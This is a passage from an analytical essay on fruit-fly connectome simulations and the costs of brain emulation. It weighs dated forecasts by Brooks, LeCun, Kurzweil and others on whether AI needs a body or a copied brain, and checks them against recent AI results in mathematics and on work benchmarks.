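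Wissner-Gross also said that moving on to a mouse would be a question "of scale, not of kind". That is doubtful even if the fly simulation were complete. Mineault notes that brains are very similar from one fly to another and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team posted a deliberately absurd model of the same kind. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) put the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, in a simulated fly body. The body sent sensory signals to a simulated network of the worm's 302 neurons, and an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs.

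The researchers trained this system by reinforcement learning. The program tried out movements, received a higher reward the more closely they matched those of real flies, and adjusted itself to increase the reward. Training changed only the artificial network that connected the worm's wiring to the body. After training, the fly walked realistically.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the sphinx's internal state changes by a rule from the wrong animal, but training can adjust the rule that turns this state into outputs until the outputs are right. The worm network only has to pass on enough information about what the body has been doing. The activity from each body signal lingers and mixes with later signals, so the 302 neurons together carry a rough record of the recent past. The trained network can learn which parts of that record are useful for choosing the next step. Engineers call this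 approach reservoir computing, and it often works even when the fixed network's connections are random.

Brunton and colleagues suggest that a random network would have worked just as well as the worm's wiring, but they did not test one. One reviewer asked for this comparison in the reviews that the journal *eLife* published with the preprint. Another pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the sphinx might be using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits to time the fly's steps. Rhythm is common in nervous systems, and the worm's wiring might do much worse at a task like navigating by sight.

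Without the comparison, nobody can tell how much the worm's wiring contributed. But realistic movement doesn't require any animal's wiring. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies like a real one, controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network trained on recorded fly movements.

A third reviewer asked how anyone could have recognised the sphinx as meaningless without knowing where its wiring came from. One way is to predict what individual neurons do and then check living flies, as Shiu and colleagues did. The sphinx has no fly neurons to check. Another way is to replace the wiring with something else and see whether performance suffers.

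In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's wiring as the layout of a network and trained it to control a simulated fly. It needed less training than networks with other layouts, so the fly's wiring may be a useful starting point for learning to move like a fly. But the trained network could still work quite differently from a fly's brain.

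### The male fly and the video games

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia research campus and others. With about 166,700 neurons, it was the largest brain map to date. The nerve cord is the most valuable addition for simulation because researchers can now follow signals from the brain to the neurons that move the legs. Earlier maps of the brain and cord mostly came from different flies. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a joined map of a female fly, in which about 1,300 neurons run from the brain to the cord and about 1,800 run from the cord to the brain.

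Within days of the male map's release, programmers were connecting it to video games. Gizmodo (2026) describes a version of the shooting game Doom in which each frame stimulates the fly's sensory neurons and their activity controls the game. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells to teach the fly to avoid damage. In another project, the simulated brain controlled Mario, who jumped and repeatedly walked into walls.

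Mineault examined the demonstrations with public code and found that most did not show a fly's brain turning what it sensed into suitable actions. One showed a fly playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Its creator said it had been trained too heavily on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the wiring or changed the strengths of its connections. These demonstrations have the same weakness as the digital sphinx, because enough training can make nearly any wiring look useful.

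### A fly that nobody trained

Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by not training anything. In October 2026, they ran the 172,433-cell joined map of a female fly with the settings from Shiu and colleagues' model. They used fixed rules to connect it to a simulated body, which they released in nine arenas with 32 odour sources in total, most of them behind walls. For comparison, they ran a rewired version in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners.

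| Version of the fly | Average number of odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.3 |
| Rewired | 5.8 |
| Without the mushroom body, an area involved in smell and memory | 3.5 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.2 |

This comparison was missing from the sphinx, and the real wiring performed far better. But the network did less of the navigating than the table suggests. The researchers wrote a rule that compared the smell on the fly's left and right to work out which way to turn. The brain model supplied one number, which determined whether the fly turned towards the smell or away from it, and how strongly. In a smaller test with three sources, Minnick and colleagues replaced this number with a constant. The fly without a mushroom body then reached all three every time, and the rewired fly reached 2.55 on average. So the measured wiring produced a suitable signal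 where the rewired one did not, but a constant could replace that signal.

The researchers also tested 15 pathways whose effects biologists know, without using the body. Seven, including those for tasting sugar and detecting an approaching object, produced the expected effects but stopped doing so after rewiring. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input.

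The failures often had clear causes. In a real fly, the neuron that triggers an emergency take-off drives a leg muscle's motor neuron partly through an electrical synapse. The wiring map shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, too few to drive the motor neuron on their own. When Minnick and colleagues added the missing electrical link by hand, the pathway worked. Another neuron turned the simulated fly the wrong way. In a living fly, this neuron steers by reducing activity in the legs on one side, but the simulated network was silent, so there was no activity to reduce.

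The model's memory also needed a correction. Real flies learn to avoid a smell when dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body. After training, none of 20 simulated flies approached a smell that all of them had approached before. But they also avoided it if the researchers gave the dopamine signal without the smell, so they had not learned to connect the two. About 68 per cent of the relevant cells fired in response to any smell, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. The simulated flies learned to avoid the specific smell only after the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its strength. They chose that value to match activity in real flies, so this part of the model was partly fitted to data.

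In another experiment relevant to whether intelligence needs a body, the team recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them in a fly that had started 30 degrees off course, ignoring its brain. It reached 2 per cent of the sources, while a fly that could still sense and respond reached 94 per cent from the same position. Navigation therefore needs constant feedback, as one would expect, but the experiment did not test whether reasoning does.

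The links between nerves and muscles are also becoming more realistic. At a neuroscience conference in November 2026, researchers at Janelia presented a model that connects each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, according to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). They also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to the right sensory neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. The model uses anatomical links in place of some of the hand-chosen ones in Eon's fly. Because the researchers used machine learning, it would help to know whether the model does equally well with its wiring shuffled.

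### The distance to a mouse and a human

The gap between fly and mammal brains is even wider in volume than in number of neurons. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a mouse's brain is 10,000 times the volume of a fly's, and a human's is 30 million times the volume.

The main shortage is of experimental data, not computing power. A single graphics processor can already simulate an insect's nervous system, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that large clusters have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain. But those simulations use highly simplified neurons, and nobody has a human wiring map to put into them.

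Wiring maps are becoming cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent maps of young zebrafish cost around $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse map would cost about $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses budgets of $1 billion for the mouse and $100 billion for the human, which would require prices of about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.20 for the human. It projects a price of roughly $1 per neuron by 2030. But mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than zebrafish neurons, and people still have to correct the software's tracing errors, so the price per neuron may not fall as quickly for a mouse or a human.

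Recording neurons' activity is harder than mapping their wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded individual pulses from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even a worm's. They estimate that the capacity to record neurons has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, while *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says that data collection has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At those rates, a 500-fold increase, roughly the difference in neuron numbers between a fly and a mouse, would take between 23 and 39 years. Faster research could shorten this, but physical limits may prevent anyone from recording individual pulses across a whole mouse brain. In that case, researchers would have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and a limited number of recordings, which makes Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result especially important.

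*State of Brain Emulation 2025* is more optimistic about animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish. It says emulations of them could arrive within a decade, and a project would probably cost a few hundred million dollars or less. A mouse project would cost at least $1 billion, and a human one at least $10 billion, starting in a decade or more.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring small animals in great detail first, collecting data on wiring, activity and chemistry from the same individuals. Researchers could then add electrical synapses, neuropeptides or glia to a model one at a time and see which improve its predictions. If the improvements stopped at some manageable level of detail, that would be strong evidence against the intricacy objection, at least for a fly.

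## What each position predicted about AI progress and what happened

Several people who argued that intelligence needs a body, or that engineers could copy a brain, also made predictions with rough dates. Such a prediction is evidence only if some result could have proved it wrong. Even then, it may come true for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, while engineers struggled to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. The older skills feel effortless because people never notice how much work the brain does.

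Moravec's paradox predicts, without giving dates, that machines will match people at chess, examinations and mathematics long before they can clear a table. A robot that did housework reliably before any computer could do advanced mathematics would have refuted this prediction. In March 2024, Yann LeCun used the paradox to ask what language models were missing. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he notes that they could pass the bar exam but couldn't learn to fill a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can do at the first attempt. The predicted order still held in late 2026, when models that did research mathematics almost always failed to get simulated dishes into a rack.

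The paradox fits the embodiment requirement badly, although people often cite it as support. If abstract reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement, they can acquire it first. Brooks started from the same evolutionary history but expected reasoning to be fairly simple to add once a machine could cope with the physical world. So far, the order in which machines have acquired these abilities favours Moravec. However, Moravec expected full intelligence to come from joining reasoning programs to robots whose abilities had been built up from perception.

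### Brooks's dated forecasts

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so it stays correct if the event never happens.

In mid-2026, Brooks declared two of his robot forecasts correct 18 months early, because he had seen no real progress on either in eight years (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

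| What Brooks forecast in 2018 | Date he gave | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that helps elderly people physically in several ways, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | Brooks counts it as correct |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | In use not before 2028 | Brooks counts it as correct |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026, affordable product not before 2035 | No demonstration |
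| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open |
| An AI system with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

Brooks's record on robots is good, especially compared with the industry's. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) mentions a chief executive who expects humanoid robots in 10 per cent of US households by 2030. Brooks scores his software predictions more generously. He predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing, although they are deep learning. He explains in the same scorecard that they are built on the same kind of network with many more layers. He was also too optimistic in expecting people to be using conversational agents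 with long-term memory by 2025. He thinks language models still lack a proper substitute for such memory.

None of these forecasts is about whether a machine without a body can do intellectual work. If robots stay clumsy while software proves theorems, Brooks will have been right about robots, but the claim that human-level intelligence needs a body will still be false.

The scorecard also repeats Brooks's 1991 distinction between situated and embodied machines. A situated machine deals with the world as it is at that moment, without relying on abstract descriptions. An embodied machine has a body and feels the immediate results of what it does. A robot that only corrects its own spin when thrown into the air is embodied but not situated. A talking robot face that responds to a person's words and movements is situated but barely embodied, because it never pushes against anything. Brooks thinks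 that current training methods ignore forces and inertia, which leaves robots merely situated, "just apps with legs and arms". This is a plausible explanation for some failures with plugs and fingers, where the models could see the task but got little information about force, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at algebra.

### What text was never supposed to teach

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made much bolder predictions about software. In a January 2022 interview, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object moves too, but he believed no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

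This clear forecast failed quickly. The first version of ChatGPT, which ran on a text-only model, appeared later that year and could answer questions of this kind. LeCun's own example was online by then, but models could also handle variations on it. He assumed that a model could learn a fact only if somebody had written it down. But a model can also infer an unstated fact from many descriptions of trays, lorries and tablecloths, much as people born blind infer what an animal's skin is like from the kind of animal it is.

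Gary Marcus had made a similar argument about GPT-2, collecting its common-sense mistakes as evidence that training on text was not enough. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes testing a newer version of GPT-3 on the same questions, plus similar ones in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples. The blog's author bet that such mistakes would keep disappearing as models got larger, which was the better forecast. GPT-3's results are more relevant here than those of recent models because GPT-3 was not trained on images.

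Later in 2022, Browning and LeCun wrote in *AI and the limits of language* that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, even if it were trained "until the heat death of the universe". They argued that language leaves out most of what people know, such as how an irregular shape looks or how to surf a wave. They also described two limits that were easier to check. Language models had "the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph", and they could explain long division but not do it. Engineers have since removed both limits without giving the models any contact with the physical world. They let models process far more text at once, and work through a calculation step by step or write a program for it.

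The main claim in that essay is much harder to refute. Browning and LeCun call the models' understanding shallow and add that it will seem deep to anyone who stays on the surface. Without an agreed test of depth, a critic could dismiss any success this way. They hint at one test, multiplying large numbers, but current models can do that.

By March 2024 LeCun was listing four abilities that he said language models lacked or had only in a very primitive form: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head* reports that he made similar remarks to the Financial Times, including that the models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". His claim about reasoning now looks wrong under any ordinary meaning of the word, given the mathematics that such systems have done since.

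### Counting a child's data

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text that trains a language model with what a child sees. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 November, gives his latest figures. The table compares them with his figures from March 2024. In both, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.

| | March 2024 | November 2026 |
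|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 60 to 90 terabytes |
| Data from the eyes each second | 20 megabytes | 2 megabytes |
| Total seen by age four | 1,152 terabytes | 115 terabytes |
| Child's total divided by the model's | About 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

LeCun rounds both of the newer totals to about 100 terabytes. The child's total was once 58 times the model's and is now less than twice as large, partly because models train on more text but mostly because he cut his estimate of what the eyes send to the brain by a factor of ten. In another interview, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he put that estimate at only one megabyte a second. Throughout, he has maintained that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.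 If that conclusion rested on the quantity of data, such a large fall in the ratio should have weakened it considerably.

A byte count is also a poor measure of what there is to learn. A child who stared at a blank wall for four years would receive the same number of bytes and learn almost nothing. The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, objected that language is already highly compressed, since people write down what they have worked out and leave out most of the rest. LeCun replied that the world is much richer than anything language can express. That may be true, but it concerns what the data contain and would hold even if the two byte totals were equal.

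His own research gives another reason to doubt the count. He argues that a system learning from video should discard details it cannot predict, such as the texture of a carpet in a room the camera has not yet shown. A large part of the child's 115 terabytes must be this kind of detail.

Intelligence doesn't require data from the eyes, since people born blind still learn a great deal through touch and hearing. Visual data isn't enough, either. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes LeCun as saying that any house cat can plan very complex actions, but a cat sees a great deal in four years, as a child does, and never learns to talk. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop, trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, but is much less capable than a child of that age.

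The evidence supports only the more modest claim that sight provides some information that text lacks. In the matched training experiments, models that had seen pictures did a few points better at spatial problems in words, which is too small a gain to support the stronger claim of "never".

### LeCun's bet on world models

LeCun decided to leave Meta in November 2025 and started a company, AMI, to build an alternative to language models. AMI raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun said that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

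The company is building world models. In an April 2026 lecture, he defined a world model as something that takes the current state of the world and an action the system imagines taking, and predicts the resulting state (Brown University, 2026). A system with a good world model could plan by predicting the results of different sequences of actions and choosing one that leads to its goal, without having practised that particular situation before.

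The hard part is deciding what to predict. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but no one knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. In LeCun's design, one network, the encoder, turns each scene into a shorter summary, and a second network learns to predict the summary of what comes next. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), LeCun compares this to the gas laws, which predict a gas's pressure while ignoring the position of every molecule. If the encoder gives every scene the same summary, prediction becomes trivial but the summaries are useless, so much of the research goes into preventing this.

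LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated, so he is not strictly defending the need for a body. His position is close to Ma and Narayanan's, except that he wants an environment much richer than websites and files. Brooks, who does defend the need for a body, is wary of the current enthusiasm for world models. He complains that people use the term to mean whatever suits them, and that some plan to learn a world model from video games, when every game already contains one that its programmers wrote.

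If AMI's systems make better robots, that would show that world models are useful, but it wouldn't prove LeCun right about language models. His stronger claim also requires language models to stop improving. GPT-6 Astra seems to count against that claim. It worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down in its own notation and used them to plan. That looks like building a world model, although Astra had trained on images and rewards as well as text.

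### Dates for copying a brain

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the most famous dates for brain copying. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that supercomputers would be powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. He expected reverse engineering of the brain to then provide effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Software began to match people at a wide range of intellectual work around then, but its developers achieved this by training it with text, pictures and rewards instead of by copying the brain. Kurzweil's date was nearly right, but the outcome gives little support to the argument for reverse engineering because he was wrong about the method.

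In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test, with two-hour interviews, by 2029. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against it, partly on the grounds that people are embodied and a machine without a body could not talk convincingly about human experience. The language models that passed a Turing test in 2025 did so in much shorter conversations, so the bet is still open, though Kapor's side looks weaker than it did.

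Henry Markram's forecast failed. In 2009 Markram, a neuroscientist who ran the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told a TED conference that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, fewer than one for every two million in a human brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he had helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. It produced brain atlases and software, but no simulated human brain. This is strong evidence that Markram misjudged the difficulty, but weaker evidence that copying a brain is impossible, because nobody had the measurements such a model would need.

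Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap was more careful. It said that if models of neurons' electrical activity were detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. The human date is too far off to judge, but the mammal date, roughly 2030 to 2040, looks unlikely to be met. Researchers are still working on worms and flies, and at the rates in the 2025 reports on brain emulation, recording methods would not be ready for a mouse until about 2048 at the earliest. Even if the date passes, the forecast will be hard to call false because it depends on how much detail turns out to be necessary, which believers in the intricacy objection would say has always been their point.

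People who said brains are hard to copy have been right so far. Some of them, including Landgrebe and Smith, concluded from this that human-level AI was out of reach, and they have a much worse record.

### Intellectual work without a body

The alternative view, that a machine needs neither a body nor a copied brain, predicts that systems without either should keep getting better at mental work. For most of the history of AI, this prediction would probably have been wrong, but by December 2026 it had held up better than the predictions of any rival view.

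Mathematics is the clearest evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. A month later the company posted solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had been given about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

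These results are hard to reconcile with the view of Google DeepMind's Tom Zahavy, as reported by IT之家. He thinks AI needs to develop physical intuition through embodied simulations in virtual environments before it derives formulas or writes code. Physical intuition ought to help with fluid flow, but there is no sign that the agents needed a simulated body to make progress on it.

The research group METR estimates how long a software task an AI model can complete by itself. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. A model that completes only half of such tasks is still far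 from reliable. The tasks also suit the way developers train the models, because a program can check the answers.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary employment. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, all of which can be done at a desk, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The best system still fails at more than half of the projects.

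The failures of current AI models don't look like the result of lacking a body, although they might be. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six models on tasks from its own research and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. These are faults of judgement that many people share, even though they have bodies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, identifies a more general weakness, that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*). Someone who believes in embodiment could argue that people learn to generalise by handling objects throughout childhood. That is possible, but so far it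 is a guess, and the models' scores on paid work rose sixteenfold in about a year without that experience.

### Forecasts that survive by changing the target

Developers stopped building their best models from text alone, so Browning and LeCun's forecast about language alone may never get a proper test. Its defenders can point out that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were trained on images too. This is a fair reading of the forecast's wording, but it makes the forecast much less important. The forecast was originally a warning that the industry was taking the wrong approach, and the same approach with images added has led to solutions of famous open problems. Defenders who credit the images for those solutions would have to explain why images improve written work so little when experimenters keep the text the same.

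LeCun's claim about reasoning has survived in a similar way. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that systems which produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best are "no longer pure LLMs". This is fair, because his objection was always to a machine that produces one word after another without looking ahead. But a second network that scores answers doesn't give the system senses or a body, so if language models needed nothing else in order to reason, they didn't need to watch the world first.

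Other defences change what counts as intelligence. LeCun now prefers the term "advanced machine intelligence", meaning the kind seen in animals as well as people, and says that current systems come nowhere near it in planning or in understanding the physical world. He also denies that human intelligence is general, since a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. This is a reasonable description of what he wants to build, but it doesn't justify a forecast about human-level intelligence, because a person who proved theorems but never learned to load a dishwasher would still count as intelligent.

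### What each side expects next

In his newest predictions, which cover the ten years to the start of 2036, Brooks says that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to have near people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical system. He also expects researchers to try artificial neurons much more lifelike than today's, whose basic design dates from 1960 or earlier, but he expects no clear winner by 2036. If one of those designs did win because of its biological detail, it would be the first good sign that the intricacy of neurons matters to machine intelligence as well as to copying brains.

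LeCun is sure that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in every domain, and equally sure that language models will not achieve this. He has risked his company on these predictions, but he has not given a date by which they could be judged wrong.

People who hope to emulate brains have mostly stopped promising to emulate a human one. They now expect to emulate the brains of flies and other small animals within about a decade. This forecast is better than Markram's because people will know fairly soon whether it was right.

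People who think human-level intelligence requires neither a body nor a copy of a brain mainly expect present trends to continue. METR finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in another year, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. But trends like this can stop without warning, and a seven-week task probably requires more of the judgement that Epoch AI found missing.
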